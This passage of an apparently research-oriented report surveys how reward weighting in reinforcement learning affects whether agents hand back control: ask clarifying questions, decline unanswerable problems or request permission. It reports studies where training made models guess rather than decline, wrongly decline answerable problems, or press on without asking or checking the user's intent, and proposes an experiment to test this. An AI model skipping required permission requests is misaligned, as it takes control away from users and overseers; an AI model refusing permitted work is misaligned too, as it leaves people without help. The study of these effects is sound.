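A third experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the choice of normalization can change which objective loses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short responses that passed every test. They then added a third reward for code that compiled and ran without errors.

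Both methods used the same three rewards and made errors less common on all four benchmarks, but length compliance, the secondary objective, suffered more under GRPO, while pass rate, the main objective, suffered more under GDPO. Under GRPO, the share of responses over the length limit rose on three of the four benchmarks (from 5.2% to 11.2% on one of them), while the pass rate rose on three and fell by 0.7 points on the fourth. Under GDPO, the pass rate fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points.

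All objectives can also lose together. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model at Apple to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, coverage and writing quality. When they added the rewards before normalizing, the model did worse than before training on all three of their benchmarks. On the one that measures correctness and completeness, it scored 38.0, compared with 43.3 before training and 52.0 with decoupled normalization. Its captions shrank from an average length of 131 to 96. A developer who checked only one benchmark might conclude that another objective had crowded out the one it measured, when scores had fallen on all three.

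Other groups have found smaller benefits from decoupling. Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards and compared average pass rates on four benchmarks. GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO had a noticeable lead only at 7 billion (48.9% against 47.3%). Decoupled normalization helps in some settings, but it isn't reliably better.

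Hu and colleagues also report that, after GRPO training, the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's working programs that ran faster than a reference solution fell from 58.9% to 40.0%, while correctness rose. The fall could come from problems the model solved only after training, rather than from correctness crowding out speed, because they measured speed only on programs that passed every test. There were about 7 of those before training and 15 afterwards. Measuring hand-backs only on completed tasks would have the same problem, because training changes which tasks are completed.

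### Objectives that finish learning at different times

If an easy reward reaches its maximum early, a fixed weight may not suit the rest of the run. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed weights with two ways of adjusting rewards during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with yes/no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A response counted as concise if it compared well with the average length of earlier ones, and as clear if it contained step words such as "first" and "second".

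The three fixed weightings gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, one third or 0.25 and split the rest equally between the other two rewards. Under GRPO, average accuracy was 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7%, respectively. Accuracy was highest and responses were shortest at the lowest accuracy weight, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The first adaptive method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the set of trade-offs found so far. Lu and colleagues tested the method with three training algorithms and three weightings. It improved average accuracy in seven of the nine comparisons and length and clarity in six each, but it improved all three at once in only four.

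The GRPO results for this method need particular caution. If the method multiplies every reward in a group by the same factor, dividing by the group's spread cancels that factor. The method should therefore have changed almost nothing, unless the version of GRPO used omitted the division or a KL term in the reward affected the result. Yet accuracy under GRPO differed from the fixed-weight runs by up to 1.8 points and length by up to 82 tokens. These gaps may show how much results vary between runs with effectively the same rewards.

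The second adaptive method changes the weights themselves. It computes a separate gradient for each objective, the direction in which that objective would move the model's parameters, and raises the weight of objectives whose gradients are large or point the same way as the others. The weights started equal, but the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight went to accuracy. With GRPO, the model still became more concise, averaging 650 tokens per response compared with at least 831 under the fixed weightings, and its accuracy matched the best of them. With RLOO, a related algorithm, the method again made responses shorter and clearer, but accuracy was 82.0%, one percentage point below the best fixed weighting.

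Adaptive weights helped less when the goals really conflicted. Lu and colleagues report that with two other 8-billion-parameter models, shortening responses consistently lowered accuracy, and both methods brought only limited gains. Moving weight between two objectives at the right time can reduce wasted training, but it can't improve both when one can improve only if the other gets worse.

A secondary objective can also be the harder one to learn. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling task in *SAW* and tracked both rewards. Correctness rose for the first 25 to 30 steps and then levelled off. Format compliance stayed near zero during that rise and improved only afterwards. Format was slower to improve, although it looks like the simpler requirement, because the model started with almost no correctly formatted attempts, while the correctness score gave partial credit that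 the model could improve on from the beginning.

The method weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean). Under GRPO, this made the 1.5-billion-parameter model learn the format sooner without slowing its progress on correctness. Final accuracy rose modestly, from 32.6% to 33.5% at that size and from 36.3% to 36.4% at 3 billion parameters. In the same experiments, GDPO without the new weights was slightly worse than GRPO at the larger size, further evidence that decoupling has no consistent advantage.

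He and colleagues also identify a weakness in decoupled normalization. When a reward is nearly the same for all attempts, dividing by its tiny spread turns trivial differences into large ones. In their example, differences of 0.05 in a nearly mastered reward become advantages of 1.41, comparable to those from a reward the model is still learning. A graded score for how well the model hands back control could cause this problem late in training, when most questions score about the same.

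Wang and colleagues address a related problem by reducing a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. This method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, with one training run per configuration. The result supports the idea that a secondary reward the model has already mastered can hold back progress on a main reward it has not.

### Predicting the loser when one reward is for handing back

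The label "secondary" does little to predict which objective loses in these experiments. Once training has gone well, an objective has to lose only if the goals conflict. Before that point, a reward that the model often earns and can easily earn more of tends to win, and one that it rarely earns may not improve. Format compliance lost even though it didn't conflict with the other goal, while short answers won despite a conflict.

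This suggests that, for hand-backs, a reward for *any* question would behave like the length reward, provided the agent already asks fairly often. Asking a question takes one message and no skill at the task, so early in training the agent may ask far too much, and its completion rate may dip.

Later in training, the fixed weight $w$ may be too small. If a hand-back ends the episode without credit for the task, the agent's growing skill can push the break-even weight above $w$, and hand-backs should then decline. The mathematics experiments support only the first half of this prediction, since the length reward stayed near its maximum for the rest of training. The later decline is an inference from the break-even rule, and it also requires the agent to keep attempting tasks during the early phase.

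A reward for handing back only at the right moment is harder to earn because the agent has to recognize those moments. It would probably behave more like the format reward, improving late or not at all if the agent rarely earned it at the start. Gulati and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they ask questions to begin with, so the same hand-back reward could make one model ask too many questions and have no effect on another.

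## What happened when models were trained to ask or to decline

Some research groups have rewarded behaviours much closer to handing control back, training models to decline unanswerable questions or agents to ask the user for missing details. Declining is simpler because it takes one step and ends the attempt.

### How training on correctness removed "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a missing quantity.

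All four models declined less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Both tests used the same questions, so the need to decline hadn't changed, and the drop looks like crowding out.

The break-even rule predicts part of this. Declining had a weight of zero, and an attempt with any chance of success earned more than zero on average, so declining was never the better choice during training. The rule doesn't explain why the models also guessed on unanswerable problems, where guessing and declining both earn nothing. Presumably they had learned to guess in general, because guessing was worthwhile on every problem they trained on.

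Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned 1. The table compares how often each model declined unanswerable questions after training without these problems and after training with them:

| Model | Word problems | Competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
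| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The models' behavior changed on factual questions even though the training data contained only mathematics. The four models' accuracy on answerable problems fell by 0 to 5 percentage points on grade-school problems and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

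This reward is effectively a weighted sum. Its average over the training set is 0.9 times the accuracy plus 0.1 times the rate of declining on unanswerable problems, which amounts to a $w$ of about 0.11. This small weight was enough for three of the models because declining on an unanswerable problem gives up no completion reward, so the two rewards hardly compete.

The two rewards compete when the model can't tell whether a problem has an answer. Let $u$ be the chance that it has none, and $p$ the chance that the model solves it if it has one. The expected reward is $u$ for declining and $(1-u)p$ for attempting. With $p = 0.5$, the model should decline when $u$ is above one third. If a correct answer earned 2 instead of 1, that threshold would rise to one half. A larger completion reward should therefore remove refusals on doubtful problems first, while the model keeps declining problems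 that are plainly unanswerable. Shi and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they didn't vary the size of the reward.

They did vary the share of unanswerable problems. At 1%, none of the models declined much more often than at 0%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a share of 30%, at which it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on answerable ones held up at that share, so it could tell the two kinds apart. It more likely failed at 10% because its training included too few unanswerable problems, or because it declined too few of them, for the reward to have much effect. At a share of 50%, accuracy fell clearly in three of the four models, from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B.

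Some of that loss may come from faulty labels. Another model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of those that Shi and colleagues checked by hand were invalid. Training may therefore sometimes have rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

### What declining costs in correct answers

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured that loss more directly in *Abstain-R1* by counting how often a model wrongly declines. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,600 worked examples, including examples of declining. They then used GRPO on a mix of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable one, declining earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model identified what was missing.

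The next table shows the results on their own test, including runs with a smaller penalty for wrongly declining and one trained without unanswerable problems:

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Full, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
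| Full, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Before training, the model declined answerable problems twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a problem could be answered. Training without unanswerable problems removed nearly all refusals. The size of this drop depends on which model the run started from. The untrained model declined 9.4% of unanswerable problems, while the model trained only on the worked examples declined 51.9%. If the run started from the second model, GRPO removed behavior that the worked examples had just taught.

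The full method restored refusals, but accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than without them. Nearly all of the drop came from problems the model wrongly declined. On the problems it attempted, the full model was slightly more accurate (71.9% against about 68%). If the two models were otherwise equally capable, the full model could have solved roughly half of the answerable problems it declined.

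The penalty should control this loss. For a problem that the model would solve 60% of the time if it were answerable, and assuming the model can always say what is missing when it isn't, declining with no penalty has the higher expected reward once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 38%. A penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 52%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 62%. Raising the penalty to 0.5 reduced refusals of both kinds, as expected. Raising it to 1 should have reduced them further, but the share of unanswerable problems that the model declined rose by four points, which may just reflect variation between training runs.

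Liang and colleagues also show that a reward can teach a model to decline without teaching it to identify what information is missing. When they skipped the worked examples and went straight to GRPO, the model still declined 65.1% of unanswerable problems, but it both declined and correctly identified the missing information in only 8.5%, compared with 55.1% for the full method. A user who is told only "I don't know" regains control of the task without learning what information to supply.

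### When completion reward makes questions worse

Unlike declining, asking can raise the completion reward, and it usually did in experiments by Sun and colleagues. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a codebase that need changing to fix a reported problem, and to answer research questions by searching documents. They replaced most users' requests with vague versions, which in the software task were about 11 words long instead of 194. A language model with access to the full request played the user.

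Training used the sum of the task, question and preference rewards described earlier. To measure the results, Sun and colleagues gave each session a proactivity score of 1 if it took little effort from the user and 0 if it took more. A question takes little effort if the full request contains the answer, more if the user can only reply "I don't know", and most if the user would have to inspect the code. The question that takes the most effort determines the session's score. A session also scores 0 if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything.

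On the software task, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Rewards used in training | Task | Proactivity | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone barely changed proactivity and lowered the preference score by almost 12 points. Training on the full sum raised both, with only half a point lost in task score. So on this task, completing the work hardly conflicted with asking considerate questions.

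The flat proactivity score under task reward probably hides a decline in the quality of the questions. The agent got much better at the task, which should have raised the score by reducing the number of wrong solutions submitted without a question, so something must have offset the gain. In a preliminary run without any bonus or penalty for questions, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and only about half were good. Sun and colleagues likewise report that without the question reward, the agent asked more and more questions that burdened the user. Completion reward made the agent careless with the user's time rather than stopping it from asking, since a bad question did not lower its reward.

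Each of the two user-focused rewards also lowered the score the other was meant to raise. Adding the question reward to the task reward lowered the preference score from 57.4 to 47.3, and adding the preference reward lowered proactivity from 42.5 to 37.8. On the research task, however, either addition raised the other score. Task reward alone again lowered the preference score there, from 64.8 to 48.2, but slightly raised proactivity, from 37.6 to 39.6.

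The preference scores call for some caution because they cover only sessions in which the agent asked something. On vague software requests, the share of such sessions rose from 50% before training to 100% with the full sum, so the scores before and after describe different sets of sessions. A drop in compliance with one formatting preference is harder to explain away. When a user wanted every question in a particular data format, the model complied almost every time at first, but only about 30% of the time after training without the preference reward. Formatting a question loses the agent almost no completion reward, so under the break-even rule it has no reason to stop. An unrewarded behaviour can apparently decline even when keeping it would barely reduce the agent's other rewards.

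### How a ceiling on the total changes the weights

The full sum worked with a bonus of only 0.05 for good questions, but this is weak evidence of how large a hand-back reward needs to be. Totals are clipped to between 0 and 1, so the bonus adds nothing to a successful attempt. Penalties still lower the score of a successful attempt, and a single question that sends the user off to inspect code cuts the total from 1 to about 0.5. On a failed attempt, the total can't fall below 0, so five bad questions score no lower than one, but a good question can still earn 0.05.

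The agent's incentive to ask on a successful attempt therefore has to come from completing the task, while the penalties determine which questions it asks. Their preliminary runs are consistent with this. Adding the penalties cut the number of questions per session from 4.65 to 0.81 and raised the share of good ones from 51% to 90%. But the number of good questions also fell, from 2.39 to 0.72, so the penalties discouraged useful questions as well as useless ones. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02.

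Because of the ceiling, a larger completion reward could also cancel the penalties for bad questions on successful attempts. If a developer doubled the reward for success to 2 and changed nothing else, an agent could ask two highly burdensome questions, lose 1, and still reach the ceiling, with the same total as an agent that asked none. At a reward of 10, almost no realistic number of bad questions would lower the total. In an ordinary weighted sum, a larger completion reward makes the penalties relatively smaller, but they still reduce the total.

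### A behaviour never learned

A model that rarely asks after training may have asked just as rarely before. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, began with a model that answered questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, such as a request for a figure that the table lists for two different years. Supervised training on examples of clarifying conversations had improved the model's answers, but it still never asked for clarification in the test.

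Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to a score between 0 and 1 for the final answer:

- An information reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the correct answer. It ranges from −0.15 to 0.6 per question.
- An ambiguity bonus gives 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. It subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one.

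They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations and bonus sizes:

| Ambiguity bonus | Information reward | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| None | Yes | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| 0.3 | No | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 68.1% | 17.5% | 0.702 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 78.9% | 18.8% | 0.703 |

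When trained on the answer reward alone, without either extra reward, the model asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries. It had asked about none before training, so the answer reward did not crowd out asking. The policy that asked most often also gave the best answers, so the model trained only on the answer reward failed to learn a behaviour that would have increased that reward.

The likely cause is that the model rarely asked questions. Training can only reinforce questions that the model sometimes asks, so the true starting rate must have been above zero even though the test found none. If it was 1%, only about one in twenty groups of five attempts would have contained a question, and most of those groups would have been for clear queries. The ambiguity bonus makes each rare question count for more, because asking instead of answering at once on an ambiguous query changes the reward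 by 0.6 before the answer score is added.

A developer who sees an agent rarely ask should therefore find out how often it asked before training. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, models declined some questions before training and fewer afterwards. The remedy in that case is to prevent training from removing the behaviour, whereas CIGAsk had to create it.

### Reading the bonus sizes

The table is only weak evidence that 0.3 is the right bonus and 0.5 is too much, because each row comes from a single run. The answer score falls from 0.736 with no bonus to 0.702 at 0.1, rises to 0.795 at 0.3 and falls to 0.703 at 0.5. It's hard to think of a mechanism that would make a small bonus harmful, a medium one helpful and a large one harmful again, and random variation between runs could account for much of the pattern. The firmer result is that every bonus tested raised the rate of asking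 about ambiguous queries from 17% to at least 68%.

The size of the bonus also matters less than it would for a flat hand-back reward. Let $a$ be the chance that a query is ambiguous and $\rho$ the size of the bonus. Asking earns $\rho a - \rho(1-a)$ on average and not asking earns $-\rho a$. The difference is

$$\rho(3a - 1)$$

This is positive when $a$ is above one third, whatever the value of $\rho$. A larger bonus therefore pulls the decision towards a fixed threshold of one third and away from the threshold the other rewards would set, whereas a larger flat reward would push the agent to ask about everything.

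A threshold of one third still allows many unnecessary questions. The best-scoring model asked questions on about 26% of clear queries, and because clear queries are far more common, these made up about 60% of all its questions. The same recipe worked much better on a different 9-billion-parameter model, which asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. How selectively an agent asks evidently depends on the model as well as the reward.

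How often a model asks also depends on who answers. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, which played the user, with a much smaller model and kept every reward weight the same. The rate of asking about ambiguous queries fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a check of eight cases, only one of the smaller model's replies matched the user's intent. The break-even rule would predict this fall, because unhelpful replies lower the chance of success after a question. Unhelpful replies also lowered the information reward, so the experiment doesn't show which effect mattered more.

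### Rewarding questions without rewarding completion

If an agent needs an answer to finish its task, rewarding only its questions might be enough to improve completion. *SpeakRL* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that made bookings for simulated customers but earned no reward for completing them. One of its two rewards depended on the quality of the question, as judged by another language model. The other gave full marks only if the response contained both a block of reasoning and a question, so it was close to a flat reward for asking.

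Its success rate nevertheless rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A simpler method that learned from pairs of successful and failed conversations reached 45.7%, so the gain probably came more from the training conversations, which were built to contain ambiguities, than from the exact reward. The researchers acknowledge that the reward does not discourage unnecessary questions and could lead the agent to ask too many in other settings.

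Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, used a reward that does discourage them. Their 300 programming and database tasks each contain three to five gaps, such as a missing value or a contradiction, that the agent discovers only as it works. Reference models succeeded in at most 5% of attempts at a task without asking, so by design, asking helps the agent complete the task.

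Commercial models tested early in 2026 still asked too little. With all the information supplied, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86.0% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to ask for the missing pieces, it solved 5.3% and found only 14% of the gaps. The best model on these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 90.7% to 39.3%. These results show that an agent can fail to ask even when asking is the only way to succeed, but they don't show why, because the models' training is not public.

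Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. They gave no reward for solving the task. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds one adds 0.55 in total, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%. Even with this low threshold, the trained model found more gaps and wasted a smaller share of its questions. It also solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

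Both studies show that rewarding a model for asking can teach it to ask. The agents had no completion reward, so the studies don't show whether a model would keep asking if it also had a growing completion reward.

### When asking lowers completion

In all four studies of asking, the questions sought information, and a simulated user was always there to reply. Asking therefore tended to raise the completion reward. This advantage may be smaller with real people. When Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers work with their agents on 100 software problems, the fully trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, while the models it was compared with asked in about 35%. It resolved 71% of the problems, against 70% for the model it was trained from. Participants could also correct the other agents after a mistake, which would narrow the gap. They preferred the fully trained agent, rating it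 3.75 on average against 3.45, and 79% thought it asked about the right number of questions.

No published study appears to have trained an agent with a fixed reward for requesting permission where asking makes completion less likely. The closest evidence comes from work on declining, where *Abstain-R1* lost about 10 points of accuracy in exchange for refusals. *Abstain-R1* preserved refusal by labelling which problems called for it and rewarding it only on those problems.

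The published rewards can still indicate what would happen to permission requests. Suppose an agent would always complete a task if it carried on, and that a refusal ends the task. Under the rewards of Sun and colleagues, carrying on earns 1. Asking also earns 1 if the user approves, because the total is capped, but at most the small bonuses if the user refuses. Any risk of refusal makes asking the worse choice. A bonus like CIGAsk's would give the agent more reason to ask, since it would add 0.3 for asking when permission is needed and subtract 0.3 for skipping the request. The agent would then ask as long as users refused less than 60% of the time. Doubling the reward for success would halve that limit to 30%.

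Nobody outside the companies can do the same calculation for a commercial agent, because no developer appears to have disclosed how it weights handing back control against completing the task when it trains a deployed product. Amazon's Alexa group contributed to *SpeakRL* and Scale AI produced the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, but both describe research models. DeepSeek published the relative weights of its rewards for correctness and format, neither of which concerns handing back control. Anthropic has described the balance it wants between stopping too often and pressing on, but that description doesn't give the reward used in training.

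## Testing whether completion reward is the cause of a fall in hand-backs

An agent's overall hand-back rate can fall during training just because the mix of tasks changes. Suppose the agent hands back control on 80% of the tasks that require it and 10% of the others. If the share of tasks that require a hand-back falls from 30% to 10% over the training run, the overall rate falls from 31% to 17%. The overall rate can also stay the same while the agent hands back less often when it should. If the share stayed at 30%, the rate on tasks that require a hand-back could drop from 80% to 50% and the overall rate would still be 31%, provided the rate on the other tasks rose from 10% to 23%.

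Hand-backs may also fall because the agent has learned to look up information it used to ask for. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the size of some boots in a pending order but can't supply the order number or email address. An 8-billion-parameter model asked for them sixteen times and never changed the order. After training, it looked up the account from the customer's name and ZIP code, found the order and made the change. Across 25 retail tasks, the trained model completed about a third, up from about an eighth before training, and asked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions per conversation.

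However, the model could answer some of those questions from the store's records, so they weren't all hand-backs. The number of follow-up replies from the customer didn't clearly change with training, although it was lower than with an untrained model 15 times the size.

Finally, a hand-back rate that is low after training may also have been low before it. Li and colleagues point out, for example, that CIGAsk's information reward gives no signal in attempts without a question. A small fall from a low rate may also be due to chance, since a drop from 2% to 1% on 200 test cases is a difference of two hand-backs.

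### Measuring required and unnecessary hand-backs separately

Three measurements, repeated throughout training, help to separate these explanations:

- **The hand-back rate on a fixed set of cases that require one.** Keeping the set fixed rules out a change in the task mix. In the missing-information cases, no tool should be able to supply the fact, because otherwise a more skilled agent would have less need to ask. In the permission cases, the user's rules create the requirement, so skill doesn't affect it.
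- **The rate on matching cases that don't require one.** These can be the same tasks with the missing detail restored or the approval already given.
- **The spread of each reward within training groups.** If few groups contain both attempts that hand back and attempts that don't, the hand-back reward has little influence on training.

If only the second rate falls, the agent has become more selective, and the developer has no reason to object. A fall in the first rate means the agent is making fewer of the wanted hand-backs, but it doesn't show why. CIGAsk and the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues use similar measures.

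The completion rate can't replace these measurements. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, two models found the user's intent reasonably often but scored much lower once the benchmark counted their questions against them and penalized badly asked ones.

The test cases should also start from the same point in the task each time. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" in recorded situations from three simulated environments. The prompt allowed the models to ask for clarification. In the household simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still took an action in 99.7% of its responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a cupboard it had just reached with an object in hand. When the next step was unclear, it acted in 28.9%. An agent that gets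 further into its tasks during training may therefore hand back control less often just because it reaches more situations with an obvious next step.

### Checking whether a missing question mattered

Liu and colleagues also ran complete tasks in three versions. The model received the full description in the first, a corrupted description with the option to ask questions in the second, and the same corrupted description without that option in the third. They corrupted descriptions by, for example, shortening "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf", or removing the rule for which result belonged in which box. If the model asked about a missing requirement, it received the full task, but any other question, such as where to find an object, got an empty reply.

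They ran five models on 150 episodes of each version in each environment, 6,750 episodes in all. When questions were possible and the description was corrupted, the models asked nothing in 82.2% of episodes. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why that figure is hard to interpret by itself:

| Environment | Success, full task | Success, corrupted, could ask | Success, corrupted, couldn't ask | Asked nothing when it could |
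|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Science experiments | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| Shopping | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100% |

In the household tasks, the model succeeded almost as often without the missing words, so it had little reason to ask. The model asked no questions in either corrupted version, so the four-point gap between them gives a rough idea of the noise. In the science tasks, the full description raised success by almost 49 points, yet the model asked in only about a fifth of episodes. In 62 science episodes, the model succeeded with the full task but failed with the corrupted one when questions were allowed. It asked no question in 59 of those failures.

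The first and third versions give estimates of $q$ and $p$ in the break-even rule. With these estimates, the break-even weight for the science tasks is about $0.35 - 0.84 = -0.49$ if a question always gets the missing requirement. An agent maximizing only completion reward should therefore have asked, so a correct calculation of that reward can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol didn't ask.

Models asked questions more often than they got what they needed. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, asked something in 44% of the corrupted household episodes but received the full task in only 29%.

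### When asking falls without a completion reward

Liu and colleagues' design shows whether a hand-back would have helped, but not why training made hand-backs rarer. Levy and colleagues changed how often a model asked questions without training it on a completion reward, which makes their work a useful comparison. Their model searched for evidence to answer a question, and at each step it either issued another search query or stopped. These queries were not hand-backs, but the rate of querying and the rate of handing back are the same kind of measurement.

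They trained the model on several kinds of example and obtained these results on 132 development tasks:

| Training examples | Asks when evidence is missing | Asks when evidence is complete | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 84.7% | 6.29 |
| Good decisions to imitate | 86.8% | 4.9% | 3.05 |
| Pairs that favour the better question | 86.0% | 1.3% | 2.47 |
| Pairs that favour asking over stopping | 99.6% | 89.9% | 6.95 |
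| Both kinds of pair | 94.2% | 57.3% | 4.23 |

Imitation made the model much more selective, mainly by removing unnecessary questions, but it also lowered the rate of necessary questions by almost ten points. Levy and colleagues trace this loss to their filtering of the training data, which left out examples where evidence was missing but none of the sampled questions was good enough to imitate. This removed 24,538 situations in which the model should have kept asking. Pairs that favoured asking over stopping included such situations, but a model trained only on those pairs asked almost all the time, even when it didn't need to.

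Each row except the first describes a single training run, and each model's rates cover only the situations it reached, so small differences mean little. The large differences still show that the choice of training examples can make a model ask fewer necessary questions. A developer who keeps only excellent hand-backs as examples could cause the same fall and wrongly blame the completion reward.

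Liu and colleagues found another change in behavior that doesn't require a completion reward. They kept a recorded situation the same but gave the model a new task for which the recorded next action was wrong. On a shopping page, for instance, the new task might call for red when the recorded action selected blue. After GRPO training, the rate at which a 4-billion-parameter model repeated the wrong action rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in household tasks and from 10.0% to 34.8% in shopping. Supervised training on recorded examples, which uses no reward, also raised the rate in most of the models they tested.

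Repeating a wrong action and failing to ask are different faults, but both can come from a habit of carrying on without checking what the user wants. Liu and colleagues weakened this habit by changing GRPO so that some below-average responses also became less likely under a similar but different task description. The rate of wrong actions fell in all three environments, and success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose by 4 to 13 points. So at least part of the habit wasn't helping the model complete tasks, which makes it different from dropping a hand-back because carrying on earns more reward.

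### Varying only the completion reward

To test the completion reward directly, a developer has to compare training runs that differ only in the size of that reward. The size should stay fixed within each run. *AgentAsk* (2025), which trains a module to ask clarifying questions between cooperating agents, gradually raises the weight on overall task success during training. If questions became rarer as the weight rose, the developer couldn't tell whether the larger weight or the module's greater skill was responsible.

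A better experiment would train copies of the same starting model with the hand-back reward fixed at 0.3 and the completion reward at 1, 2, 4 or 8. All copies would see the same tasks and the same simulated user. If the starting model rarely hands back, the developer should first train it on examples until it does so in perhaps 30% of the cases that require it, so that later training can strengthen or weaken the behavior. Permission cases and missing-information cases need separate runs because training on one kind could affect the other. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, refusals spread from mathematics to factual questions.

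The algorithm should subtract the group mean but not divide by the group's spread, because dividing shifts the break-even point. Without the division, a larger completion reward also makes the updates larger. A control run that multiplies *both* rewards by 8 would show whether larger updates alone change the result.

For the permission cases, using tasks that the agent already completes almost every time helps because its skill has little room to grow. If the simulated user refuses 10% of requests and a refusal ends the task without credit, the break-even weight is about 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at the four levels of completion reward. Since the hand-back reward is 0.3, requests should be common at the first two levels and disappear at the other two, with the switch at a completion reward of 3. The switch should move to 6 if the user refuses 5% of requests and to 1.5 if the user refuses 20%,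 a pattern that a general habit of carrying on wouldn't produce.

The developer should write down what each explanation predicts before running the experiment:

| Explanation | Permission requests as completion reward grows | Questions about missing facts as completion reward grows |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out with a single break-even weight | Sudden switch | No fall |
| Crowding out with many break-even weights, or with a KL penalty | Steady fall | No fall |
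| Greater skill at finding facts | No change | Same fall in every run |
| General habit of carrying on | Same fall in every run | Same fall in every run |
| Too few hand-backs to reinforce | Near zero in every run | Near zero in every run |

As an example of the second row, with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a starting rate of 30%, the formula given earlier predicts request rates of about 76%, 54%, 14% and 0.3% at the four levels when the user refuses 10% of requests. A steady fall can therefore have the same cause as a sudden switch. The KL penalty must have the same strength in every run, or its effect can't be separated from the reward's.

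The missing-information cases are a check on the whole explanation, because a larger completion reward should only strengthen the incentive to ask for a missing fact. If these questions become rarer as the completion reward grows, the break-even rule can't explain the decline. A noisy completion signal that hides the benefit of asking would be a more likely cause.

Skill may also grow at different speeds in different runs. To measure this, the developer can test the model at each checkpoint while blocking it from asking questions, as Liu and colleagues did. If the model succeeds more often on the missing-information cases without asking, a fall in questions may be justified.

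### How normalization can cancel the change

The experiment can't work if the algorithm normalizes the two rewards separately before adding them, as GDPO does, because dividing the completion reward by its own spread cancels the multiplier. The four runs would then differ only by chance. A developer who found the same hand-back rate in all of them might conclude that completion reward doesn't crowd out hand-backs, even though the multiplier never changed the training signal.

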